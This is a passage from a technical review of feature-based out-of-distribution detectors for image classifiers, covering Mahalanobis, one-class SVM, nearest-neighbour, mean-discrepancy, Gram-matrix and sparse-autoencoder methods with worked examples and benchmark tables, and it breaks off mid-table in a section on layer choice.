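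The source of the weights matters more. For each pair of ID and OOD datasets, Lee and colleagues tuned ε and the layer weights on 1,000 images from that pair. The detector in the last row had therefore been fitted to house numbers from SVHN before it was tested on SVHN, which made it partly a classifier of CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

They also tried tuning without OOD images. In their place they used adversarial images, made by changing every pixel of an ID image slightly so as to mislead the classifier. The results for ResNet-34 varied widely:

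| Training data | OOD data | Caught, tuned on OOD images | Caught, tuned on adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.4% | 75.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 90.9% | 56.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 91.9% | 41.9% |

In the two CIFAR-100 cases, softmax confidence caught only about 20%, so the Mahalanobis detector still did better. But the claim in the paper's introduction that this kind of tuning maintains performance doesn't match the bottom rows of the table.

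Tuning on the wrong OOD set can be just as harmful. When Kamoi and Kobayashi ran the original method on a DenseNet (another convolutional design) trained on CIFAR-100, it detected LSUN images with an AUROC of 97.9% after tuning on LSUN but 68.8% after tuning on SVHN. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) leaves out the weighted sum of layers, on the grounds that it requires explicit OOD data and that such tuning biases a detector towards the OOD set used. The multi-layer version also did poorly on later benchmarks. Müller and Hein report in *Mahalanobis++* (2025) that researchers have since switched to computing the distance from the penultimate layer alone.

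### One-class support vector machines

A one-class support vector machine (SVM) can draw a boundary of almost any shape around the training data, whereas the Mahalanobis detector draws an ellipsoid around each class. Schölkopf and colleagues published the one-class SVM in 2001.

1. Choose a measure of similarity between two activation vectors, usually exp(−γ‖a − b‖²). It equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a speed that γ controls.
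2. Find a weight for each training vector and a threshold ρ, such that the weighted sum of similarities reaches ρ for most of the training data. A setting called ν limits the share of training vectors that may fall outside the boundary. Vectors well inside it get a weight of zero, and the rest are the support vectors.
3. For a new input, compute the weighted sum of its similarities to the support vectors. If the sum is below ρ, call the input OOD.

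The choice of γ can change whether the detector accepts an input. For example, two training images might have activations of 0 and 2 in a single channel, each image with a weight of 0.5. With γ = 0.1, the threshold ρ is 0.835, so an input at 1 passes with a weighted sum of 0.905 and an input at 5 fails with 0.244. With γ = 1, ρ is 0.509 and the input at 1 has a sum of 0.368, so the detector rejects it even though it lies halfway between the two training examples.

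The method makes no Gaussian assumption, but it assumes that one similarity scale suits the whole layer. It has to store the support vectors, which make up at least a fraction ν of the training data, or at least 2,500 vectors for ν = 0.05 and 50,000 training images. Training time is a bigger obstacle because, with standard algorithms, it grows at least as fast as the square of the number of examples.

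Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, found that a one-class SVM did worse than their own nearest-neighbour method on the same activations from a network trained on CIFAR-10. Averaged over several OOD sets, the SVM's FPR95 was 52.27%, compared with 11.07% for the nearest-neighbour method. They were testing a rival to their own proposal, and a different γ might have helped the SVM, but the gap is large.

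### Distance to the k-th nearest training example

Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour detector stores the penultimate-layer activations of every training image, with each vector scaled to length 1. It scales a new input's activation vector in the same way, measures its Euclidean distance to each stored vector, and uses the k-th smallest distance as the OOD score.

Using k greater than 1 helps prevent an odd training image from making an unusual input look usual. Suppose the stored activations of one channel are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 5.0, where 5.0 is an outlier that may come from a labelling mistake. An input at 4.9 is only 0.1 from its nearest neighbour, but with k set to 2 its score is the distance to its second-nearest neighbour, which is 3.7. This example leaves out the normalisation, which is only meaningful with more than one channel. Sun and colleagues used a k of 50 for CIFAR-10, 200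 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet.

*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets the threshold from ID data. It computes the k-th neighbour distance for each of the n reference images, sorts the distances, and takes the one at position n(1 − α), where α is the acceptable share of false alarms. With 10,000 reference images and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 9,500th distance.

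Storing all 1.2 million ImageNet vectors, each with 2,048 numbers, takes about 10 GB, but a random 1% of them worked equally well in Sun and colleagues' tests, with k reduced to 10. For a standard ResNet-50, FPR95 was 54.32% with the sample and 54.68% with the full set. Scoring an image with the sample took 7.04 milliseconds, the same as softmax, while the Mahalanobis detector took 35.83 milliseconds.

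Dividing activation vectors by their length lowered FPR95 on ImageNet by 61 percentage points for a network trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together. Without this step, ID images could look more isolated than OOD images, because their activation vectors were longer and long vectors tend to be far from one another even when they point in similar directions.

Sun and colleagues also justify the method theoretically. A small k-th neighbour distance means that many training vectors lie close by, so the distance estimates the density of ID data. They prove that thresholding the distance is equivalent to an estimated optimal classifier if OOD inputs are equally likely to appear anywhere that ID density is low. The fox from the earlier example breaks that condition, because its activations are likely to lie close to those of dogs.

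Nearest neighbours had the lower average FPR95 in two comparisons, but did worse on most of the individual OOD sets. On CIFAR-10, with ordinary training, the averages were 29.15% for nearest neighbours and 37.94% for the Mahalanobis detector. The Mahalanobis detector did better on three of the five sets, including SVHN (9.24% compared with 27.97%), but its average was higher because it did very badly on two sets of scenes. On ImageNet, the averages were 54.68% for nearest neighbours and 58.41% for energy. Energy did better on three of the four sets, and the advantage of nearest neighbours came entirely from Textures (10.90% compared with 53.72%), where Bitterwolf and colleagues found many objects from ImageNet classes.

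### Deviation of channel means from their training averages

The cheapest of these scores needs only a subtraction. For each channel, Neural Mean Discrepancy is the mean activation of the input minus the mean activation of the training data:

NMD = (mean over positions for the input) − (mean over positions and training images).

For the fox and the fur channel in the earlier example, the difference is 1.9 − 1.0 = 0.9. Dong and colleagues collect the differences for every channel in every layer into one vector.

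A trained network often already stores the training averages. Many networks contain batch normalisation, which rescales each channel during training and keeps a running average of its mean. After each batch of training images, a typical implementation updates the running average to 99% of its old value plus 1% of the new batch's mean. Dong and colleagues read these averages from the trained network, so they didn't have to process the training images again.

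Their simplest score is the average size of the discrepancies. It reached an AUROC of 99.9% on batches of four images, either all from CIFAR-10 or all from SVHN. Single images are noisier, and some channels matter more than others, so to score single images they trained a small classifier on the discrepancies of ID and OOD images. This again requires OOD examples. When no real ones were available, they made artificial ones by cutting ID images into 16 blocks and shuffling the blocks. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, AUROC was 95.4% after training on real CIFAR-100 images and 90.1% after training on the artificial ones. The 90.1% is a fairer estimate of performance on unknown data, and it was still better than the 87.1% for energy on the same network.

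The method's main weakness is that it compares every input with one average for all classes. Suppose a channel has a mean of 1 for dogs and 0 for trucks, with equal numbers of each. The training average is 0.5, so typical dogs and trucks both differ from it by 0.5, while a strange object with an activation of 0.5 matches it exactly. A linear classifier that uses only this channel can't separate the OOD object from both classes, because its value lies between theirs, but a small neural network can if it is given suitable OOD examples.

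Dong and colleagues' detector adds little running time. They measured 6.72 milliseconds per image for a plain ResNet-34, 7.54 with their detector added, and 25.7 with the Mahalanobis detector. The four detectors compare as follows for one layer of 512 channels and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

| Detector | Main assumption | Numbers stored | Extra work per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Every class forms an ellipsoid of the same shape | About 136,000 (10 means and a covariance matrix) | One distance per class, plus a backward pass for perturbation |
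| One-class SVM, ν = 0.05 | One similarity scale suits the whole layer | At least 1.28 million | One similarity per support vector |
| k-th nearest neighbour | Unfamiliar inputs point in directions with few training vectors | 25.6 million, or 256,000 for a 1% sample | A search through the stored vectors |
| Neural Mean Discrepancy | Unfamiliar inputs shift the channel means | About 1,000, with a linear classifier | A subtraction and a small classifier |

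### Where the Gaussian assumption fails

The Mahalanobis detector assumes that the activations of each class are Gaussian and that all classes share one covariance. Sun and colleagues ran a formal test of normality on each class, and the activations failed it. This alone is weak evidence against the detector, because with thousands of images per class such a test can detect departures from normality that are too small to matter.

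The assumption that all classes share one covariance is easier to fault. Kamoi and Kobayashi point out that the output layer compares activations with its weights largely by direction, so each class's activations stretch outwards from the origin in a different direction. Classes spread this way can't all have the same covariance.

For example, if class A has a variance of 1 along one direction and class B has a variance of 9, the shared variance is 5 when both classes have the same number of images. An input 3 units from the mean of A is 3 standard deviations out and should count as unusual, but its squared distance under the shared variance is only 9/5 = 1.8. An input 6 units from the mean of B is only 2 standard deviations out, yet its squared distance is 36/5 = 7.2. The detector can therefore accept unusual members of A while rejecting ordinary members of B.

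None of this seems to matter when the OOD data are pictures of house numbers. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested the single-mean version with all layers and perturbation, and it reached an AUROC of 99.10%, compared with 99.14% for the original. The problems appear with harder OOD data and larger networks. Müller and Hein examined SwinV2-B, a vision transformer (a type of network that processes an image as a set of patches). It classifies ImageNet pictures with 87.1% accuracy, but the Mahalanobis detector had an FPR95 of 58.2% on NINCO. With another transformer, which had a lower accuracy of 84.5%, the detector's FPR95 was 31.3%.

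They traced the difference to the lengths of the activation vectors. In high dimensions, nearly all Gaussian vectors have similar lengths. For example, with 1,024 dimensions, a mean of zero and a variance of 1 in every direction, almost all lengths fall between 30 and 34. The lengths in SwinV2-B varied far more than the fitted Gaussians predicted, both within and between classes. In the second transformer, the lengths roughly matched the prediction.

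Short vectors then got normal scores whether the image was ID or OOD. This explains the failure on plain black or single-coloured images, which produce small activations and therefore short vectors. The Mahalanobis detector for a SwinV2 network failed 10 of 17 tests with simple synthetic images, where failing a test meant accepting at least 10% of its images as ID.

### Repairs

*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) proposes the relative Mahalanobis distance. This method fits one more Gaussian to all the training data, regardless of class, and scores an input by its squared distance to the nearest class minus its squared distance to this overall Gaussian.

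Suppose two classes have means of (−2, 0) and (2, 0), and each class has a variance of 1 in both directions. The overall variance is then 5 in the first direction and 1 in the second. An ID image at (2, 3) clearly belongs to the second class but is unusual in the second direction, which doesn't separate the classes. An OOD image at (0, 0) lies midway between the two class means.

| Input | Squared distance to nearest class | Squared distance to overall Gaussian | Relative distance |
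|---|---|---|---|
| ID image at (2, 3) | 9 | 9.8 | −0.8 |
| OOD image at (0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The ordinary distance ranks the OOD image as more normal, and the relative distance corrects the order. But it does so by cancelling everything in the second direction. An image at (2, 10) also gets a relative distance of −0.8, however unusual it is in that direction. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiment, most of the evidence that house-number images were OOD came from directions with little use for classification, so the subtraction may remove the information that made the original detector work.

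The results are mixed, as expected from this reasoning. Müller and Hein compared detectors on 44 ImageNet classifiers and averaged FPR95 over five OOD sets. The relative distance improved the mean only slightly, from 42.5% to 41.8%. The improvement was larger on NINCO, at 4 to 5 percentage points. For a standard ResNet-50, however, the relative distance worsened the five-set average from 49.5% to 62.5%.

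Lafon and colleagues keep the Gaussian model and learn a correction to it. They report that Gaussian models detect far-OOD data well but near-OOD data poorly, while energy computed from the logits shows the reverse pattern. Their method adds the output of a small neural network to the Gaussian score. Training lowers the combined score for real ID activations and raises it for artificial ones sampled from the model, with a penalty that keeps the correction small. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, the correction reduced FPR95 on near-OOD data by 4.7 percentage points and left far-OOD results stable. The method requires no OOD images, but it adds a training stage, and avoiding one was the appeal of the Gaussian detector.

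The simplest repair, which nearest-neighbour detectors also needed, is to divide every activation vector by its length before computing the class means, the covariance and the distances. Müller and Hein's Mahalanobis++ does this, which lowered the mean FPR95 over the 44 networks from 42.5% to 34.9% and the number of failures on synthetic images with SwinV2 from 10 to none. Applying the same step to the relative distance lowered its mean FPR95 from 41.8% to 38.9%.

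Normalisation helped most of the networks, lowering FPR95 by 7.6 percentage points on average. The average would be about 6.6 points without one ResNet-50, trained with a contrastive loss, whose FPR95 fell from 95.5% to 44.5%. Three networks got slightly worse. Two were transformers whose vector lengths were already close to those expected under a Gaussian, which supports the explanation. The third was a standard ResNet-50, whose FPR95 rose from 49.5% to 52.0%.

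All these results come from the penultimate layer, and normalisation could hurt detection in earlier layers. Suppose two edge channels have pooled activations of 4 and 2 for a sharp photograph of a dog, and blur halves both. Dividing each vector by its length turns both (4, 2) and (2, 1) into (0.89, 0.45), so the detector gives the sharp and blurred photographs the same score. Detecting covariate shift may therefore require the vector's length, which normalisation discards.

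## What do feature correlations and sparse features add?

Most of the scores described so far start from channel means, which can't show whether two patterns occur in the same place. Suppose that every dog in an invented training set has brown fur, and that one channel of a middle layer responds to fur and another to the colour brown. The network then receives a picture of an Arctic fox, white against bare brown ground, and classifies it as a dog. With four positions per channel, the activations might look like this:

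| Picture | Fur channel | Brown channel | Channel means | Co-occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 |
| Arctic fox | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |

No score based on channel means can separate these pictures. Adding standard deviations doesn't help, because all four are 0.5. We can separate them by co-occurrence, which we compute by multiplying the two channels position by position and adding up the products.

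### The Gram-matrix detector

Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, built a detector that measures the co-occurrence of every pair of channels in every layer. If F is a matrix with one row per channel and one column per position, the Gram matrix of the layer is

G = F Fᵀ.

The entry in row i and column j is the co-occurrence of channels i and j, and the diagonal holds each channel's sum of squared activations. All four entries are 2 for the dog, while for the fox the diagonal entries are 2 and the others are 0. Like the channel means, the matrix hardly changes when the dog moves within the picture.

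When Sastry and Oore examined OOD images that their detector had missed, they found that many tiny activations could add up to an ordinary total. They therefore added higher-order Gram matrices,

Gᵖ = (Fᵖ (Fᵖ)ᵀ)^(1/p),

where the powers apply to each entry separately. For example, a channel with activations 2, 0, 0, 0 and a channel with activations 1, 1, 1, 1 both have a diagonal entry of 4 at order 1. At order 10, the entry is still 4 for the first channel but only 1.15 for the second. High orders therefore respond mainly to peaks, which average pooling hides. The detector uses orders 1 to 10, since larger powers would need extra computation to avoid numerical overflow.

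The rest of the method takes four steps.

1. For each class, take the training images that the network assigns to that class. Record the minimum and maximum of every Gram entry, for every layer and order.
2. For a new input, compare each entry with the limits for the predicted class. The deviation is 0 inside the limits, (min − value)/|min| below them, and (value − max)/|max| above them.
3. Add up the deviations in each layer, and divide the sum by the average deviation of held-out ID images in that layer.
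4. Add up the results for all layers. Reject the input if the total exceeds a threshold that 95% of ID images stay below.

To continue the example, suppose the co-occurrence of fur and brown ranges from 1.6 to 2.5 among the training dogs, and the diagonal entries are within their limits. At order 1, the dog's deviation is 0 and the fox's is (1.6 − 0)/1.6 = 1. If held-out ID images have an average deviation of 0.2 in this layer, the layer contributes 1/0.2 = 5 to the fox's total. A second layer with many more channels might give the fox a deviation of 30 when the average is 20, which adds 30/20 = 1.5. The fox's total is then 6.5, compared with about 2 for an average ID image, so a threshold of 4 would reject it. Without dividing by each layer's average, the second layer would contribute 30 of the 31 points, although the fox is much more unusual in the first.

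An unusually strong combination of patterns can add any amount to the deviation, but a missing combination can add at most 1 per entry, because no entry can be negative after a ReLU.

Storing limits for every pair of channels takes a lot of memory, because a layer with 512 channels has 131,328 distinct entries at each of the ten orders. Sastry and Oore therefore used the sum of each row, which leaves 512 numbers per order, and found that this changed the results by less than 0.5%. The row sums still separate the pictures in the example, since each row adds up to 4 for the dog and 2 for the fox.

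### Comparing the prediction with the layers that led to it

The detector uses the limits of the predicted class in every layer to check whether the prediction is consistent with the intermediate activations. If the network classifies a picture as a dog, the picture's activations should resemble those of other pictures classified as dogs.

Comparing an input's activations with those of its predicted class corrects a weakness of Neural Mean Discrepancy, which compares every input with one average for all classes. It is also stricter than the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector, which finds the nearest class separately in each layer and could match an input to dogs in one layer and to horses in the next. However, it may also reject a real dog misclassified as a truck, because it compares the dog's activations with those of trucks. That is a false alarm only if the system should reject OOD inputs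 but not classification errors.

"Path" is a loose description, however, because the detector scores each layer separately and adds up the scores. It doesn't check whether the activations in one layer fit those in the next, so an input passes if its activations are within the limits in every layer, even if no training image had that combination of activations.

### Strong results on far-OOD data

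*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with Gram Matrices* (Sastry and Oore, 2020), the later conference version, compared the detector with softmax confidence, ODIN and the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector. Across 32 combinations of network, training data and far-OOD data, the Gram detector was best in 22, about equal to the best in 7, and second in 3. The table shows some of the results for a ResNet-34, as the percentage of OOD images each detector caught while accepting 95% of ID images.

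| Training data | OOD data | Softmax | Mahalanobis | Gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, shrunk | 49.8% | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, cropped | 48.6% | 81.3% | 89.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 50.5% | 87.8% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 33.3% | 41.6% | 32.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN, shrunk | 18.8% | 90.9% | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN, cropped | 18.7% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 20.3% | 91.9% | 80.8% |
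| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 19.1% | 20.2% | 12.2% |

The comparison favours the Mahalanobis detector in one respect, because its settings were tuned on samples of each OOD dataset, while the Gram detector used no OOD images. With the adversarial tuning described earlier instead, the Mahalanobis detector was about 40 percentage points behind the Gram detector on both shrunken LSUN and SVHN for the network trained on CIFAR-100.

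Two details make the Gram detector's results less impressive. First, Lee and colleagues reported 96.4% for their own detector on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, not the 87.8% used in this comparison. Their figure would reduce the Gram detector's advantage from about 10 percentage points to about 1. Second, for the network trained on CIFAR-100, the Gram detector caught 96.6% of the shrunken LSUN scenes but only 64.8% of the cropped ones. Shrinking leaves visible artefacts, which led Zhang and colleagues to exclude such images from their benchmark, and a detector sensitive to fine texture may have been detecting these artefacts. Cropping also changes what a picture shows, so the artefacts may not explain the whole difference.

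### Weak results on near-OOD data

The Gram detector was worse than plain softmax confidence at telling CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 apart. With the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the detector's AUROC was 79.0%, compared with 86.4% for softmax. The gap was wider with a DenseNet (72.0% compared with 89.3%). On a later benchmark, Zhang and colleagues measured a near-OOD AUROC of 58.66% for the Gram detector on CIFAR-10.

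Sastry and Oore doubted the obvious explanation, that Gram matrices describe texture and the photographs in the two CIFAR sets have similar textures. Researchers often use Gram matrices to describe texture in style transfer. This works poorly with ResNets and DenseNets, yet Sastry and Oore's detector did slightly better on these networks than on VGG networks. They also found that images with similar ordinary Gram matrices could have different higher-order ones.

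They suspected that the minimum and maximum caused the problem. Every value between these limits counts as equally normal, and a single odd image can widen them permanently. If one of the training dogs were white and photographed on brown ground, the minimum co-occurrence of fur and brown would drop from 1.6 to 0, and the Arctic fox would no longer deviate at all. More training data makes this problem worse. A later software implementation, documented in DEEL's *Gram method*, therefore replaces the two extremes with quantiles, such as the values that cut off the lowest and highest 1%. One odd dog among thousands then has almost no effect, and extra data makes the limits more accurate. DEEL reports that the change improved detection in its experiments.

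Sastry and Oore also combined softmax confidence with Gram deviations, using a network trained with outlier exposure, which teaches a classifier to give uncertain answers on an extra set of unrelated images. With CIFAR-100 as the training data and cropped LSUN scenes as the OOD data, softmax detected 69.5% of the OOD images, the Gram detector 69.7%, and the combination 83.1%, so the two scores must have missed partly different images. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, however, the combination detected 72.9%, slightly less than the 73.9% for softmax alone.

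### How much do the correlations contribute?

An ablation by Sastry and Oore suggests that the off-diagonal entries, which hold the co-occurrences, are not what makes the detector work, contrary to what the example at the start of the section suggests. They used the diagonal entries, the off-diagonal entries or both, and measured deviations either from the minimum and maximum or from the mean in units of variance. The table gives the average percentage of far-OOD images detected across several networks and datasets.

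| Gram entries | Deviation from minimum and maximum | Deviation from mean |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal only | 95.4% | 86.6% |
| Off-diagonal only | 95.6% | 90.1% |
| All | 95.7% | 89.9% |

When deviations were measured from the minimum and maximum, adding every correlation to the diagonal raised the average by only 0.3 percentage points. The diagonal describes each channel separately, by its squared activations and, at higher orders, by its peaks, so most of the detector's success on far-OOD data doesn't depend on correlations. Correlations helped more when deviations were measured from the mean. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on shrunken TinyImageNet images, the percentage caught rose from 68.0% with the diagonal to 84.2% with the off-diagonal entries.

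Other parts of the method contributed more. Removing the division by each layer's average deviation lowered the full detector's average from 95.7% to 90.4%. But it improved near-OOD detection for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, from 32.8% to 42.2% of CIFAR-100 images, so the best version for far-OOD data is not the best for near-OOD data. Higher orders helped in 24 of 28 cases but reduced detection of CIFAR-100 images by both networks trained on CIFAR-10. Sastry and Oore couldn't explain these exceptions.

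They also tested one block of layers at a time and found that early blocks were generally much more informative than late ones, especially for networks trained on CIFAR-100. This difference may partly reflect artefacts from resizing, since many of the OOD sets consisted of shrunken images.

### Sparse autoencoders

A Gram matrix is computed directly from the network's channels, but a single channel may respond to several unrelated patterns, and one pattern may be spread over many channels. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate the patterns by converting a layer's activations into a new set of features, only a few of which are active for any given input.

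A sparse autoencoder has three parts. An encoder turns the activation vector into one number per feature, and a sparsity step sets most of these numbers to zero. A decoder then tries to reconstruct the original activations as a sum of fixed directions, one per feature, weighted by the remaining numbers. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the reconstruction error. *SPG* (2026), which uses sparse autoencoders to find anomalies in images, describes two common ways to get sparsity. One penalizes the total size of the features, and the other, a top-k rule, keeps the k largest features and sets the rest to zero.

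Suppose a layer has two channels and the autoencoder has four features, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). An input produces the activations (1.2, 1.6). If the encoder takes the dot product of these activations with each direction, the features are 1.2, 1.6, 2.0 and 0. With k = 1, only the third feature remains, and the decoder reconstructs the activations exactly, since 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). The autoencoder therefore describes activity in both channels with one feature.

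Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept, such as fur or wheels. Makhzani and Frey used top-k autoencoders to learn image features in 2013, and researchers later found that sparse autoencoders could extract interpretable features from language models. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to vision transformers. However, training rewards only accurate reconstruction from a few active features, so a feature may not match a human concept.

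### SAID: similarity to the predicted class

Karmacharya and colleagues published the detector SAID (Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Detection) in July 2026. They train one top-k autoencoder for each of four layers, using only the activations of ID training images, and leave the classifier unchanged. They then encode the training images and store each class's mean code for each layer.

For a new input, the score in layer l is the cosine similarity between the input's code z and the mean code μ of the predicted class:

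s_l = (z · μ) / (‖z‖ ‖μ‖).

The final score is the average of s_l over the four layers, and a low average means the input is probably OOD. Like the Gram detector, SAID checks whether the hidden layers support the predicted class.

For example, an autoencoder might have the features fur, snout, wheel and leaves, and dogs might have a mean code of (3, 4, 0, 0). A new dog with the code (4, 3, 0, 0) has a cosine similarity to this mean of 24/25 = 0.96. An OOD picture that the network also classifies as a dog, with the code (3, 0, 0, 4), has a similarity of 9/25 = 0.36. Doubling a code doesn't change its similarity, because cosine similarity depends only on the relative strengths of the features. Karmacharya and colleagues found that cosine similarity worked better overall than the other distance measures they tried.

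The codes are less sparse than the description suggests. For ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, each autoencoder has 2,048 features, of which 128 (6%) are active in the two earlier layers and 384 (19%) in the two later ones. Detection improved as k, the number of active features, increased, and levelled off only at about 448. The method therefore doesn't depend on extreme sparsity, and very sparse codes may lose information needed for detection.

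### Results on ImageNet

Karmacharya and colleagues tested SAID on two networks trained on ImageNet-1K, using eight OOD datasets for semantic shift, and compared it with seven other post-hoc detectors. Each row of the table shows the AUROC of SAID and of the best baseline, which varies by row.

| OOD data | SAID, ViT-B/16 | Best baseline, ViT-B/16 | SAID, ResNet-50 | Best baseline, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
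| SSB-Hard | 72.6% | 72.6% | 64.3% | 72.5% |
| NINCO | 87.3% | 87.2% | 78.4% | 81.9% |
| iNaturalist | 96.4% | 97.2% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
| Textures | 95.3% | 92.5% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 92.9% | 92.4% | 87.5% | 89.7% |
| MNIST | 98.6% | 94.7% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 98.2% | 95.0% | 99.6% | 97.9% |
| COVID | 98.1% | 96.1% | 97.6% | 98.5% |
| Average over all eight | 92.4% | 89.4% | 89.6% | 89.3% |

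On the transformer, SAID beat the best baseline on average, with an AUROC 3.0 percentage points higher and an FPR95 of 26.4% rather than 33.9%. But its largest gains came on handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), medical images (COVID) and textures, which look very different from most ImageNet photographs. On SSB-Hard and NINCO, where the OOD objects are harder to tell from ImageNet classes, SAID was about level with the best baseline. Without the digits, clothing and medical images, its lead in average AUROC shrinks to 1.4 points.

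The case for SAID on the ResNet is weak. Its average AUROC was only 0.3 points above the best baseline, ViM, which combines the logits with unusual directions in the penultimate activations. SAID's average FPR95 was slightly worse (30.5% compared with 29.3%). On SSB-Hard, SAID was 8.2 points behind a score that uses only the largest logit. Without the digits, clothing and medical images, SAID's average AUROC was 84.0%, compared with 84.3% for the largest-logit score.

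The covariate shift tests used ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes) and ImageNet-ES, which varies lighting and camera settings. SAID had the highest average AUROC on both networks.

### Which layers help, and for which detectors?

Karmacharya and colleagues also scored each transformer layer separately. SAID detected NINCO and ImageNet-R best at the final layer, and Textures and ImageNet-C best at earlier layers. NINCO and ImageNet-C fit the expectation that semantic shift appears late and covariate shift early, but ImageNet-R and Textures do not. ImageNet-R is a covariate shift because its classes are familiar, but a cartoon dog differs from a photograph in its shapes and proportions as well as its edges. Textures counts as a semantic shift, but its close-up surface patterns should already be detectable in layers that respond to simple patterns.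 The best layer for detection seems to depend more on how an image differs from the training data than on whether the shift is classed as covariate or semantic.

A two-dimensional map of the codes supports the result for ImageNet-C. In layers 4 and 7, images with the same type of corruption grouped together, while in the final layer the corrupted images largely overlapped with clean ones. Such maps can distort distances, so the AUROC results are better evidence.

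Using all four layers instead of only the final one raised SAID's AUROC on every dataset. The gain could come from the extra layers or from their sparse coding. To separate the two effects, Karmacharya and colleagues added intermediate layers to two other detectors, using both raw activations and sparse codes. The nearest-neighbour score improved with both, and by more than SAID did. The relative Mahalanobis distance got worse in some cases. This may be because early layers don't separate the classes well, so the distances to the nearest class and to the overall mean are similar and their difference is mostly noise.

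The improvement in the nearest-neighbour score shows that intermediate layers can help without an autoencoder. Karmacharya and colleagues argue that SAID still performs better in absolute terms, but they cite results from the standard single-layer nearest-neighbour detector. A fairer test of the autoencoders would compare SAID with a nearest-neighbour detector that uses the same four layers.

They also point out that SAID stores less than a nearest-neighbour detector. SAID keeps one mean code per class and layer, or 4,000 codes in total for ImageNet, while a nearest-neighbour detector would need about 1.2 million vectors per layer. Sun and colleagues found that a 1% sample works equally well, which would reduce this to about 12,000 vectors per layer. SAID requires training a separate autoencoder for every layer, which Karmacharya and colleagues acknowledge takes a lot of computation.

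### Can we trust the concept labels?

Unlike a Mahalanobis distance, a sparse code might help explain why an input looks unusual. Karmacharya and colleagues labelled each feature by asking GPT-5.5 what the ID training images that activated it most strongly had in common, which might give a label such as "spiders on a spider web". They then asked GPT-5.5 whether the labels of the most active features fitted each of 200 ID images, 200 images with a semantic shift and 200 with a covariate shift. The labels fitted ID images more often than either kind of OOD image, and the difference was larger in later layers.

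This is weak evidence that the labels are accurate. The same model wrote and judged them, so it could make the same mistake twice. Its instructions were also to reject only labels that clearly didn't fit, which probably raised agreement for all the images.

More seriously, the comparison favours ID images by design. The labels describe ID training images, so many of them name things that ID images contain. If a fox activates a feature labelled "white and brown dogs", the judge should say that the label doesn't fit the image, even if the label describes the feature perfectly. The results for covariate shift are more informative because the classes stay the same, but blur and noise may also make it harder for the judge to recognise what an image shows.

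The labels also cover only a few of the features that determine the score. The test used the three most active features in each layer, while SAID's similarity depends on 128 or 384 active features. An explanation based on three of them could leave out the features that made the score low.

*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* argues that an explanation of a vision model should be understandable, testable in controlled experiments, and precise enough for researchers to use it to change the model's behaviour. SAID's labels are easy to understand, but the agreement test doesn't address the other two requirements. A better test would be to remove the object or pattern named in a label from an image and check whether the feature becomes inactive and the OOD score changes as expected. Until that is done, the labels are best treated as suggestions about where to look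 when the detector rejects an image.

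## Which layers carry the signal?

Three teams have searched for the best layer in trained networks and reached different conclusions. Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output*, found it near the start or middle of the network. Guglielmo and Masana found that the best layer depends on the kind of shift. Meza De la Jara and colleagues found that the final layer usually works best on its own. The teams used different scores, networks and out-of-distribution images, which explains much of the disagreement.

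### A one-class SVM at every layer

Abdelzad and colleagues suspected that features trained to separate classes might be poor at separating ID from OOD inputs. They expected an earlier layer to do better and searched for it in four steps.

1. In each layer, replace every channel with the mean of its absolute activations.
2. Fit a one-class SVM to these channel means, using only the training images.
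3. Score the ID test images and the images of one OOD dataset. Set the threshold to accept 95% of the ID images, and compute the detection error, which is half the share of ID images rejected plus half the share of OOD images accepted.
4. Keep the layer with the lowest detection error.

The threshold always rejects 5% of the ID images, so the search picks the layer with the lowest FPR95. For example, an FPR95 of 10% gives a detection error of 2.5% + 5% = 7.5%. The SVM is trained without OOD images, but the choice of layer depends on them. For the networks trained on CIFAR, these images came from TinyImageNet.

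In a ResNet-44, the best layer was the 13th residual layer for CIFAR-10 and the 9th for CIFAR-100. ResNet-44 has 21 residual blocks, so if each block counts as one layer, both are closer to the middle of the network than to the start, although the paper calls them early. In a VGG-16, the best layer was the second of 13 convolutional layers for CIFAR-10 and the pooling layer just after it for CIFAR-100, both of which are early in the network.

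The table gives the AUROC on TinyImageNet for the SVM at the chosen layer and for three other detectors. If a cell has two values, the first is without input perturbation and the second is with it.

| Network and training data | Softmax | ODIN | Mahalanobis | SVM at chosen layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 87.6% | 90.9% / 91.4% | 90.5% / 90.9% | 95.9% / 97.1% |
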